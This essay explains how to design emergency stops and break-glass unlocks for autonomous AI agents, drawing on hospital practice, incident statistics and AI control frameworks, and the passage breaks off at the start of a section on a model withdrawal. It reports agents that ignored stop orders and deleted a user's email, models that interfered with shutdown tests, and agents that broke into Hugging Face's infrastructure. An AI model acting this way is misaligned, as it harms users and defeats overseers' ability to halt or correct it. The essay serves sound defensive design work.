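# Designing a human emergency override for autonomous AI agents without creating a backdoor

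## What an emergency override is and how it can become a backdoor

An emergency override lets a person immediately interrupt a system's normal operation or bypass its normal rules. Examples include the red button on a factory machine and the key a firefighter uses to take control of a lift. People who run AI agents need something similar. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as payment systems, code or email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Manus AI, an agent that automates web searches, software development and online purchases. Much of the appeal of such agents is that nobody has to watch each step, but this also means that a problem can continue for a while before anyone notices it.

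A hypothetical company that pays its suppliers this way runs 40 copies of one agent, each paying one $500 invoice a minute. A faulty data import scrambles the suppliers' bank details, and all 40 copies begin paying the wrong accounts, losing the company $20,000 a minute. When a clerk notices ten minutes later, the company has lost $200,000.

The clerk needs to halt the agents, and somebody also has to correct the bank details. To prevent fraud, the company's software accepts a change to bank details only after a second person approves it, but the only approver on duty is on a plane. Meanwhile, no supplier gets paid, including a haulier who refuses to unload until the money arrives.

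### Stops and unlocks

A stop is an override that takes power away from an agent by pausing it, cutting its access or ending it. An unlock is an override that lifts a safeguard so that a person or an agent can do what the system normally blocks. The phrase "manual override" unhelpfully covers both, even though misusing an unlock can do much more harm. Pressing the stop for no good reason leaves 40 agents idle and irritates some suppliers, while someone who abuses the unlock can send a supplier's money to their own account. Using the stop first also keeps the loss from growing, which gives the clerk a few minutes to show that the unlock is necessary.

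*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, quotes the EU AI Act's requirement that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state", meaning that the halted system does no further harm. An agent that halts after sending a payment but before recording it is not in a safe state, since it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. The article also distinguishes a stop from everyday supervision, which is continuous. A stop is a fail-safe for when the ordinary safeguards have already failed.

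An unlock makes sense only in a system with rules about who may do what. A credential is whatever a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a smart card or a cryptographic key. Access control uses that identity to decide what its holder may see or change. Most organisations write the rules for jobs rather than individuals, which is called role-based access. *Role Based Access Control*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, credits David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn with formalising the idea in 1992 and attributes its later dominance to the administrative cost it saves. In the payment company, an accounts clerk may read supplier records and a finance manager may approve changes to them. The agents also have credentials and a role, which let them pay invoices but not edit bank details. The system records all this activity in an audit log, which NIST's glossary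 describes as "a chronological record of system activities".

### Break-glass access, step by step

Hospitals have for decades used unlocks called break-glass access. Staff open a record they normally aren't allowed to see, give a reason, and leave an entry in the log. The name comes from fire alarms behind a glass cover (Brucker and Petritsch, *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, 2009).

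Hospital S. João in Porto is a well-documented case. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) set out a design for the hospital's electronic records, which more than 500 doctors used every day. The ordinary rules let doctors see all patients' information except the most sensitive, such as HIV or cancer results, and gave named doctors extra rights case by case. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) described a working version that guarded genetic reports, to which eleven doctors had ordinary access. For any other doctor, the sequence ran roughly as follows.

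1. The doctor selects a genetic report. The system checks the doctor's profile and refuses.
2. A warning appears in place of the report: the doctor lacks authorisation, may go ahead anyway, and will have to answer for it.
3. The doctor backs out or gives a reason. In the 2006 design the screen stays frozen until the doctor decides. The working version offers ready-made reasons, urgency among them, and a box for writing another. (One of the most common choices was really a complaint, that the doctor ought to belong to the authorised group.)
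4. The report opens.
5. The system writes a log entry with the time of the warning, the session, the report, the doctor's decision and the reason. It does this even for doctors who back out.
6. The doctor's superior receives a weekly summary by email and can demand a justification or start disciplinary action. This is after-the-fact review: checking, once someone has used an override, whether the use was justified.

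Other systems add an expiry time. Australia's national health record grants emergency access to the clinician's organisation for five days, according to *My Health Record emergency access function*, guidance from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC. Five days may suit a hospital stay, but even thirty minutes would be more than a clerk needs to correct bank details. The American Medical Association (2025) describes a US practice in which users must also authenticate a second time before the chart opens, and designated security or compliance staff monitor each access. The functional model for electronic records from the health-data standards body HL7 (2025) requires the log to capture the organisation, the system, the time, the network address and the rationale, along with the user's identity if the system has it.

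The clerk's unlock could follow the same pattern. When the clerk tries to edit a supplier's bank details, the software refuses, then shows a warning. The clerk types that an import has corrupted the records and that the approver can't be reached. The software unlocks only the affected records for half an hour. It logs every change, and the finance director reads the log the next morning.

### Why hospitals let staff in

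Hospitals cannot write access permissions that anticipate every situation. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, describes care as unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, and concludes that in a crisis the availability of information comes before privacy. Ferreira and colleagues express the same preference as "maximum freedom" of access with "maximum responsibility" for exceptional actions. They had also observed that professionals could walk into the paper records room and read any file, and were punished only if someone saw them and became suspicious. Break-glass access was stricter than this in one respect, because it left a record.

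When in doubt, a hospital lets its staff in, whereas most safety-critical systems deny access. The usual default in access control, which Brucker and Petritsch also adopt, is to deny any action that no rule permits. Hospitals depart from this default because wrongly refusing access can kill a patient. Wrongly granting it exposes a record, which is a real injury, but one that a reviewer can find and an employer can punish.

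The documents behind the practice were first concerned with systems that nobody could get into. The HIPAA Security Rule, which governs electronic health information in the United States, made an emergency access procedure a required part of access control in 2003. One commenter had objected that emergency access was not access control. The health department replied in the Federal Register's *Health Insurance Reform Security Standards* (2003) that controls remain necessary in an emergency, though they may look very different, and gave the example of a disaster that cuts the power. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards* (2020) requires organizations to establish emergency access procedures but does not mention warnings or reason boxes. This requirement is likely to stand for some time, since the department has moved its planned amendments to the Security Rule from May 2026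 to July 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

A year after the rule, three associations of medical equipment makers in the United States, Europe and Japan published a white paper, the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004). It addressed cases where normal login fails or the user cannot complete it. Brucker and Petritsch summarise its remedy as creating emergency accounts in advance, handing them out in a controlled form such as a printed page or a smart card, monitoring their use, and cleaning up afterwards. Some organisations kept the printed details in an actual glass cabinet.

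Business software adopted the same approach, often by issuing temporary accounts with broad rights and more detailed logging. Brucker and Petritsch preferred to let users override one permission at a time, under emergency levels that an organisation can switch on and off. Their version is safer for the payment company, because an envelope containing a password with unlimited access would let the clerk fix the bank details but would also let anyone else who found it do anything in the system.

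### When an override becomes a backdoor

That envelope is close to what security people mean by a backdoor, though official definitions differ on whether a backdoor must be secret. NIST's *backdoor* entry has "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system", which would exclude any override described in the manual. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes a definition from a 2020 US commission on cyberspace, "an intentionally designed vulnerability that enables access to a computer system". Under that definition, an override can be a backdoor even if it is well intended and fully documented. For someone designing an override, authority is a better test than secrecy. A backdoor is a way past a system's safeguards that someone can use without proper authority, so a documented emergency account is a backdoor if three former employees still remember its password.

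Any override also enlarges the attack surface, which NIST's *attack surface* entry defines as the set of points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. Adding such a point is worthwhile only if the override works, and it can fail in three ways.

An emergency override may not work in time. Stop time runs from the first harmful action to the last effect that the stop failed to prevent. Suppose the wrong payments begin at 9:00. The clerk notices at 9:10 and needs until 9:13 to find the right button. The agents check for a stop command only every few minutes, and the next check is at 9:15. The stop time is 15 minutes and the loss is $300,000, even though nothing in the stop mechanism broke. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will be effective for agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible steps.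 Hesitation adds to the delay. People tend to avoid an emergency stop when the restart is slow and costly, according to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026).

The wrong person may use the override. A fraudster who steals the clerk's credential, or phones with a convincing story about an urgent correction, can use the clerk's unlock to redirect a supplier's invoices, which the agents will then pay. This is easier for an insider, who already has a valid credential and a good idea of which excuses work. The agent itself could also misuse the override. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes in its definition of interruptibility that an agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for pausing, redirecting, stopping or reversing it.

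An override can also become a backdoor without anyone breaking it, by turning into a routine bypass, which people use so often for ordinary work that it replaces the normal rules. If the company's approver leaves early on Fridays, the clerk will soon discover that the unlock works then too. Ferreira and colleagues worried in 2006 that managers might receive too many notifications to bother checking them, and in the working version a little over half of the unauthorised attempts went ahead after the warning. A thief's single entry is hard to spot among sixty that all give urgency as the reason.

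Fixing one of these failures can easily worsen another. If the company requires a second approver for every override, the fraudster will find it harder to misuse one, but each minute spent waiting for a signature before a stop will cost the company $20,000.

### What carries over from hospitals

Hospitals are an unusually valuable source of evidence because they have measured how their staff use break-glass access. But hospital break-glass unlocks access for trained professionals with careers to lose, while most AI proposals are for stopping agents. The Singapore document lists the EU's stop button, a Chinese framework that calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", and Singaporean advice to run kill switches where the agent cannot reach them. One exception is *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions before they take effect. It includes a break-glass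 path on which a human operator signs an emergency request, using credentials that the agents never hold.

Each hospital finding therefore needs testing before anyone applies it to agents, and some may suggest the wrong design. The hospital habit of letting people in when in doubt seems to suit the payment company's stop better than its unlock, because a needless stop causes a delay, while a needless unlock can lose the money. A warning screen seems to suit the unlock better. It gives a merely curious doctor a reason not to open a patient's chart, but it could also deter a clerk who is right to press a stop button.

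## Choosing what the override does to a running agent

The payment company's stop button could slow the agents down, cut the power to their machines, or do something in between. Each option leaves something running, and a clerk who doesn't know what that is may walk away while the system is still losing money.

*The Law of Stop* covers 1,213 incidents of AI harm and finds no stop in roughly 80% of them. Among the incidents where a stop would have been possible, those involving informational and economic harms mostly lacked a person with the legal authority to order it, while those involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. Two language models coded the incidents, and problems stopped early may never reach a database, so the 80% could be too high. Still, anyone who runs agents should probably start by building a technical way to stop them.

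### The range of interventions

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to provide a graduated series of interventions, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. It cites IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which calls such a series a "containment ladder". The table applies a longer ladder to the payment company.

| Intervention | What it halts | What it leaves running | What it damages |
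|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Most new payments | Everything, at a lower rate | Suppliers wait longer |
| Pause | The agents' next steps | Queued payments, helper agents, valid credentials | The agents' picture of the accounts goes out of date |
| Hand over to a person | The agents' decisions on the invoices in question | All other invoices | Speed |
| Isolate from the network | Traffic to and from the agents' machines | The agents, and payments that have already left those machines | Remote monitoring, and other programs on the same machines |
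| Revoke credentials | Actions that need the credential | The agents, which may keep trying | Other programs that share the credential |
| End the process | The agents' computation | Queued payments, scheduled jobs, helpers on other machines | Unsaved work, and clues to what went wrong |
| Undo the effects | Nothing | Whatever was running before | Correct work done since the restore point |

The options are only roughly in order of severity, since revoking a widely shared credential can disrupt more than ending one process. Undoing the effects comes last because it doesn't stop the agents. A clerk who starts reversing payments while the agents are still processing 40 invoices a minute will fall behind.

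Slowing the agent down suits a clerk who suspects a fault but isn't sure. Limiting each copy to one payment every ten minutes cuts the possible loss from $20,000 to $2,000 a minute, and a false alarm only delays some suppliers' payments a little. Once the clerk has seen the wrong account numbers, slowing down is no longer enough, because it still allows losses of up to $2,000 a minute.

A pause freezes each agent between steps with its memory intact, so the company can resume quickly. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* distinguishes this kind of intervention from an emergency stop. After an emergency stop, someone has to restart the system, whereas during an intervention it stays active in the background and takes over again after a set time or event. For example, some truck drivers switch off the brake assistant when cars merging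 from a slip road trigger unwanted braking, then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time and signalled its return would prevent this. The chapter also ranks interventions by how much planning they require of the user. Delaying one warehouse order until a storm has passed requires among the least, and changing a rule that affects several connected processes requires among the most. The ranking is based on a theory of how people plan their actions, and the chapter reports no experiments of its own to test it.

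Automatic resumption would be a mistake for the payment agents because they endanger the company while they are running, whereas the truck is in danger while its assistant is off. If the agents resume after thirty minutes and the bank details are still wrong, the losses start again while the clerk is on the phone to the bank. A timed pause is fine for a single doubtful invoice, but an emergency stop should last until someone with the authority to restart the agents lifts it.

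Even a well-timed restart carries a risk, because paused agents resume with outdated information about the accounts. If the clerk pays the haulier by hand during the pause, an agent that had the haulier's invoice open may pay it again. Each agent therefore has to reread the accounts before it takes another step.

Handing the task to a person keeps some of the work going. Bengio and colleagues also want operators to be able to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the workflow, and mention that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can do this. Human speed limits how much work can continue after a handover. The 40 copies process 40 invoices a minute, so if a clerk needs two minutes for each, the company would need 80 clerks to keep up, though one clerk could still pay the haulier.

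Isolation and revocation both leave an agent's program running but cut off its access to other systems. Isolation cuts off everything on the machine, including any tool that would have shown the clerk whether the stop had worked. Revocation is narrower, but how narrow depends on how credentials were assigned before the emergency. If all 40 copies share one payment credential, revoking it blocks payments from all of them, and from the payroll program if it uses the same one. If each copy has its own, the clerk can block one faulty copy, but needs a command that revokes all 40 credentials at once when the copies share a fault. Some services check a credential only at login, so the command also has to close open sessions.

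Ending an agent's process often stops it only briefly, because software that manages many copies of a program usually restarts any copy that shuts down. If a clerk ends 40 agents without also switching off the restarts, 40 new ones may be running within seconds, all reading the same scrambled bank details.

Cutting the power is even blunter. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, considers a local cutoff technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable" (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). That is true for a company that controls its own servers, but the payment company may well rent its machines and have no cable to pull. Losing mains power doesn't necessarily stop a data centre either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their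 grid connection.

### Why a typed request to stop is not enough

Many people's first reaction to a misbehaving agent is to tell it to stop. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. According to Ahmed's Fortune column, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026), Yue had tested the agent on a small list of emails, then gave it access to her whole inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began rapidly deleting her messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, in her words, "like I was defusing a bomb". She posted screenshots of her instant messages ordering the agent to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database,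 reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

Both of Yue's safeguards, the instruction beforehand and the order during the deletions, were text. An agent built on a language model chooses its next step by processing text, which includes the original task, the results of earlier steps and whatever the user has just typed. A request to stop is one more input, and the model may give it too little weight or not receive it until a long series of steps has finished. Older instructions can also be lost. When the record of a task grows too long for the model to take in at once, many agents condense it ("compaction"), and the summary can leave out a rule such as "confirm before acting". Ahmed mentions compaction in passing, and reports Yue's admission that an inbox of that size was too much for instructions that had worked in the test.

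This is one user's account of one mishap, and later agents may respond to typed requests more reliably. But a request relies on the judgement of a model whose judgement has just failed. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

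Under the interruptibility principle in the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues therefore ask developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms "outside the agent's reasoning loop", as privileges of the surrounding system. The organisation that deploys the agent decides how serious an anomaly must be to trigger each intervention. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for both halting the agent and reversing its effects.

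As a precedent, the contributors cite Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system, which forbid agents from disabling the back key or the functions that end a process. The Singaporean advice to keep kill switches beyond an agent's reach came from a case study of OpenClaw itself. The contributors acknowledge that the evidence for their ten principles varies considerably in maturity. For interruptibility, they mostly cite policies and frameworks, and they give no measurements of how often such a stop works. The argument for an external stop is strong mainly because it doesn't depend on predicting how a model will respond.

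The payment company can build its external stop as a gateway, a small program that every payment request must pass through. The clerk's button sets a switch, which the gateway checks before forwarding each request. The agents' credentials don't let them change the switch or send payments by another route. After the clerk presses the button, the agents may keep composing payments, but none gets through. Checking the switch at every request also stops payments sooner than having the agents check for a stop command every few minutes.

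If the connection between the button and the gateway breaks, pressing the button does nothing. Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a remedy for data-centre chips, which would work only while they received a message every minute. The company could similarly use a payment credential that expires after 60 seconds unless a control program renews it. Pressing the button would stop the renewals, and so would a broken connection. At worst, the agents would keep running for one more minute, which would cost $20,000. However, a crash in the control program would also stop every payment, even when the agents were working perfectly.

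### Payments and helpers already under way

A gateway controls what enters the payment system, but approved payments may already have passed it. Suppose they wait in a queue for three minutes before going to the bank. At 40 payments a minute, the queue holds 120 payments when the clerk acts. At $500 each, they total $60,000.

Halting only the model prevents new approvals, but the queue still empties and the full $60,000 goes out. Meanwhile, the clerk's screen may show 40 idle agents.

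Revoking the payment credential stops the queued payments only if the payment service checks the credential as each payment leaves the queue. If it checks only when a payment joins the queue, all 120 payments have already passed and the company loses the same $60,000. An auditor can find out which applies in advance by queuing a small test payment, revoking the credential and watching whether the payment leaves.

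Recalling the queue is certain to save the $60,000 if the bank has not yet received the payments. But recalling it does not by itself stop the agents, which refill the queue at $20,000 a minute.

The company should freeze the queue, close the gateway, and then pause the agents. Freezing the queue comes first because each second of delay there sends out another $333. Once the queue is frozen, new approvals pile up harmlessly while the clerk completes the other two steps. A single button can do all three, so the clerk doesn't have to remember the order under pressure. It should hold the queued payments without deleting them, because they are also a list of what the company still owes.

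Helper agents cause a similar problem. An agent can start others to do part of its work, and Bengio and colleagues note that this is increasingly common in real deployments. Imagine that each payment agent has a helper that retries failed payments. Closing the gateway makes payments fail, so the helpers start retrying them. If they run on other machines, pausing the 40 agents doesn't stop the helpers, and when the gateway reopens they resubmit the failed payments with the old bank details.

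The company can guard against this by giving helpers only credentials that expire with the parent agent's, so that revoking the parent's access also revokes theirs. It can also keep a register of every helper and scheduled job, outside the agents' control, and use it to end each one during a stop. Limiting how many helpers and jobs can exist keeps the register manageable. Anthropic's framework for managed agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, restricts how far agents can delegate and how many can run at once in a session. Even so, the contributors list ending helpers and background tasks among the subjects that need further study before organisations can safely retire agents. A designer should assume that a stop will miss something, and check for activity afterwards.

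### How broad a stop to use

An override that stops everything will also stop things that were working properly. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts possible stops by level, from the hardware and power that an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. At each level, whoever has technical control of the stop may not be the system's developer or owner.

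Every level offers both narrow and broad actions. On the network, an operator can block one address or disconnect many. In the physical infrastructure, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. So a designer can't make a stop precise just by choosing software over hardware. For example, revoking every credential in the payment company is a software measure that would stop the whole business.

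Feldgoise and colleagues suggest settling four questions before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which intervention will stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. For the payment company, the least disruptive combination that works is probably freezing the queue and closing the gateway. The clerk can verify it by watching the bank's list of outgoing payments. The agents' status display isn't enough, because payments can keep leaving the queue while the agents are idle.

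The narrow options have to exist before the emergency. In June 2026, as *The Law of Stop* recounts, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Global access to the public model returned only on 1 July. That order concerned access to models, not a runaway agent, but an operator can face the same problem. If all 40 copies of an agent share one credential, a fault in one forces the operator to stop them all.

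Sometimes nobody knows where an incident originates. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know which model was behind the intrusion. The company had still stopped the activity by closing the route the agents had used, rebuilding the affected machines, and revoking and replacing the exposed credentials. It did not need to identify the agents because every measure applied to its own systems. Chasing the agents individually would have been much harder, since they worked from many short-lived computing environments.

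The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company first halted the test runs on 19 July and discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's notice. Hugging Face had protected its own systems, but it could not stop agents running on someone else's computers, and they kept running for days.

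Likewise, the clerk can freeze the queue as soon as wrong account numbers appear on outgoing payments, and look for the faulty import after the payments have stopped. But if the cause is outside the company, closing the company's own gateway won't remove it, and someone else will also have to act.

### Halting in a safe state

The EU AI Act does not define what counts as a safe state, so for now designers have to write their own definition. *The Law of Stop* lists this among the hard questions that such rules rarely answer. It surveys forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to be able to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. The EU Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the stop requirement, now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028,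 depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents*.

*The Law of Stop* compares several older kinds of machinery. An escalator can usually stop at once, though a sudden halt can injure riders. A process plant, such as a refinery, has to shut down in sequence. An agent that only reads and summarises documents is like the escalator. The payment agents are more like the plant, because each invoice involves several steps that have to agree.

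For agents that pay a company's invoices, a reasonable definition of a safe state has four conditions. No payment leaves the company, and nothing restarts by itself. The records mark each invoice as paid, unpaid or uncertain. The logs survive so that a reviewer can reconstruct what happened.

Pausing the agents directly makes this hard to achieve. If the clerk freezes them instantly, up to 40 invoices may be left half-processed, with the payment sent but not recorded. If the clerk lets each agent finish its current invoice, up to 40 more wrong payments go out, costing $20,000. Closing the gateway first avoids most of this problem, because each agent then attempts its payment, is refused, records the invoice as unpaid and halts.

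That leaves only the few payments that were passing through the gateway at that instant. To avoid paying these twice if an agent restarts and tries again, the company can attach a unique reference to each invoice and have the payment service reject any reference it has already processed.

Other tasks cannot be stopped safely right away. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some customers in both and others in neither. The safe state may be the end of the current batch, so the designer should keep batches small enough that finishing one is never a disaster.

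### When an action cannot be undone

Halting the agents does not recover money they have already paid out. In a risk management framework cited by Bengio and colleagues, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI argue that stopping an agent is insufficient without a way to reverse its impact. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as a unit. At the payment company, one bundle might contain an approval, a payment, a ledger entry and an email to the supplier. To undo the bundle, the software would apply the opposite of each action, starting with the most recent.

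A rollback can't undo every action. The company can reverse a ledger entry, but it can't unsend the email, and it can recover the payment only if the money is still in the receiving account and the bank cooperates. A careless rollback can also make matters worse. If the company restores its ledger to the version from 9:00, it erases the record of every payment since then. The money is still gone, but the invoices look unpaid, so the agents will pay them again when they restart.

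Delayed execution is the better protection for such actions. The system accepts the agent's decision but waits before carrying it out, so anyone with the right authority can cancel it first. Email services that let users "unsend" a message for a few seconds do this by holding the message before sending it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement* describes a warehouse system on the same principle, in which the AI decides to reorder goods and a person can change the quantity or timing before the order goes any further.

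The payment queue already delays payments briefly, and lengthening that delay can greatly reduce losses. Suppose the agents approve the first wrong payment at 9:00 and have approved $260,000 by 9:13, when the clerk freezes the queue. With a three-minute queue, everything approved before 9:10 has left, so the company loses $200,000 and saves $60,000. With a fifteen-minute queue, the first wrong payment would not leave until 9:15, so the company loses nothing.

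The delay also holds up actions when nothing is wrong. Fifteen minutes hardly matter for most invoices, but they matter to a haulier waiting to unload, and an agent that blocks cyberattacks would be useless if each block took effect fifteen minutes late. The company can vary the delay with the risk. Ledger entries can take effect immediately because they are easy to reverse. Payments to an account the company has paid many times can go after three minutes, and payments to a new or altered account after fifteen or more. The faulty import altered every supplier's account, so every payment would have had the longer delay.

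The company also has to check the payments while they are on hold. A program could compare each account number with the one on the supplier's previous invoice and alert the clerk to a sudden run of changes. Without such a check, the company may not discover the problem until a supplier phones to ask about a missing payment, and a fifteen-minute delay would only postpone that call.

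## Choosing who may stop an agent and who may restart it

The clerk sees the wrong account numbers at 9:10. If only an operations manager may press the stop button, and the manager doesn't answer the phone until 9:25, the wait costs $300,000. That is a good argument for letting everyone press it, but it would be reckless to give everyone the other two emergency powers, unlocking the bank details and restarting the agents.

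### Who could hold each power

| Who decides | Stopping the agents | Unlocking the bank details | Restarting the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | Quickest, since whoever notices can act | Anyone could redirect a payment | Anyone could cancel a justified stop |
| A named operator | Knows what the stop will do, but may be away | Is accountable, but one dishonest or deceived person is enough | Knows the system, but may be in a hurry to clear the backlog |
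| Two people together | Waiting for the second costs $20,000 a minute | A fraudster needs an accomplice or a second victim | One can check the other's repair |
| The supplier of the AI model | Can halt a faulty model for every customer, but doesn't see the company's accounts | Has no reason to hold this power | Can confirm that the model works, but not that the bank details are right |
| A government | Can compel a firm that refuses, but seldom acts within minutes | Has no reason to hold this power | Can insist on proof of a repair, but may take weeks |

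Only someone standing beside an escalator can press its stop button, but anyone on the internet can press one on an unprotected web page. For the payment agents, the nearest equivalent of "anyone present" is probably anyone in the accounts office or the technical team who has logged in to the company's network.

Requiring two people to approve the unlock makes sense, but if only two people qualify and one can't be reached, the agent stays locked. The company needs a larger group of approvers so that two are always available.

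The supplier's stop is less complete than it looks, because switching off the model doesn't hold back the payments already in the company's queue.

### The escalator button and its two errors

For decades, anyone present has been able to stop an escalator, but bystanders don't always do so. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* reports that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, but no rider pressed the marked stop button beside him. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past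 and that the first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

All of those riders had the authority to stop the escalator, but they may not have noticed the button or known that they were allowed to use it. The transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders that they could. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time another rider pressed the button (Elevator World, 2026). The woman hurt her hand. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, since the earlier death had also been in the news. But reminding people costs little, and the payment company could tell every new clerk where the button is and that nobody will punish an honest mistake.

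The opposite error is to stop the escalator for no reason. An emergency stop is immediate and can throw riders off balance, so for ordinary stops some escalators use a "glide stop", which slows the steps over a distance of up to 60 inches. Washington's transit authority avoided drawing attention to its emergency buttons because it worried about pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

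Restricting the stop button to trained people wouldn't necessarily prevent hesitation. Pilots are about as well trained as operators get, and they have the means and the duty to abandon a landing and go around when the approach becomes unstable. Yet they do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project that *The Law of Stop* cites.

A better reason to restrict who may stop an agent is that stopping can be dangerous. In July 2013 a fire broke out on the lead locomotive of an oil train parked on a slope in Quebec. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, following railway instructions. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

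Some industries therefore let anyone raise the alarm but leave the decision to a trained person. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. On modern British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it instead alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

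The train alarm is a good model for agents. The clerk's button can close the payment gateway immediately, because closing it is safe at any time. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records between databases, the same button could instead alert an operator, who would let the current batch finish.

A button that only raises an alert has to show that someone has received the alert. When smoke filled a carriage at London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

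### What 1,400 incidents show

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, tries to measure how often AI systems lack a stop and what is missing when they do. Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,480 harms and near misses involving AI. He developed rules for classifying them from 80 of the incidents, then gave the remaining 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model read a summary and up to eight news reports per incident, without seeing the other's answers.

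The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. A stop had to interrupt the system while it was still doing harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as having no stop.

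In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Only 13% of the stops came from anything like a kill switch. In most of the others, an organisation with the power to halt the system decided to halt it.

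In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. Perez attributes 506 of these gaps to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. The final coding lists no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

The pattern reverses for agents. Among systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, missing authority accounts for only 14% of the gaps (5 of 35 incidents), compared with 87% among systems with no autonomy. In the other 30 incidents, the technology was missing. Those involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system, so the result that matters most to the payment company is based on the six software agent cases.

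The larger split between authority and technology is also less reliable than it looks. Under the coding rules, harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, automatically counted as a lack of legal authority, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Perez discloses this and notes that nobody can yet screen such content reliably before publication, which would be a reason to call many of these gaps technical.

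In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements using his own judgement and rules fixed in advance. He also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The finding that most recorded incidents had no stop looks secure, because it also holds among the incidents that both models coded identically. However, the database may miss failures that somebody stopped early.

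For a company that owns its agents, the 340 unused stops may be the most useful figure. The authority Perez found missing was often authority over someone else's system, such as a court's power over a website. The payment company, by contrast, already has the right to halt its own agents, so it only has to decide which employees may do so and make sure they know.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

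A government used this power in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, went only to selected organisations, mainly for defending computer systems. On the evening of 12 June both models went offline for everyone.

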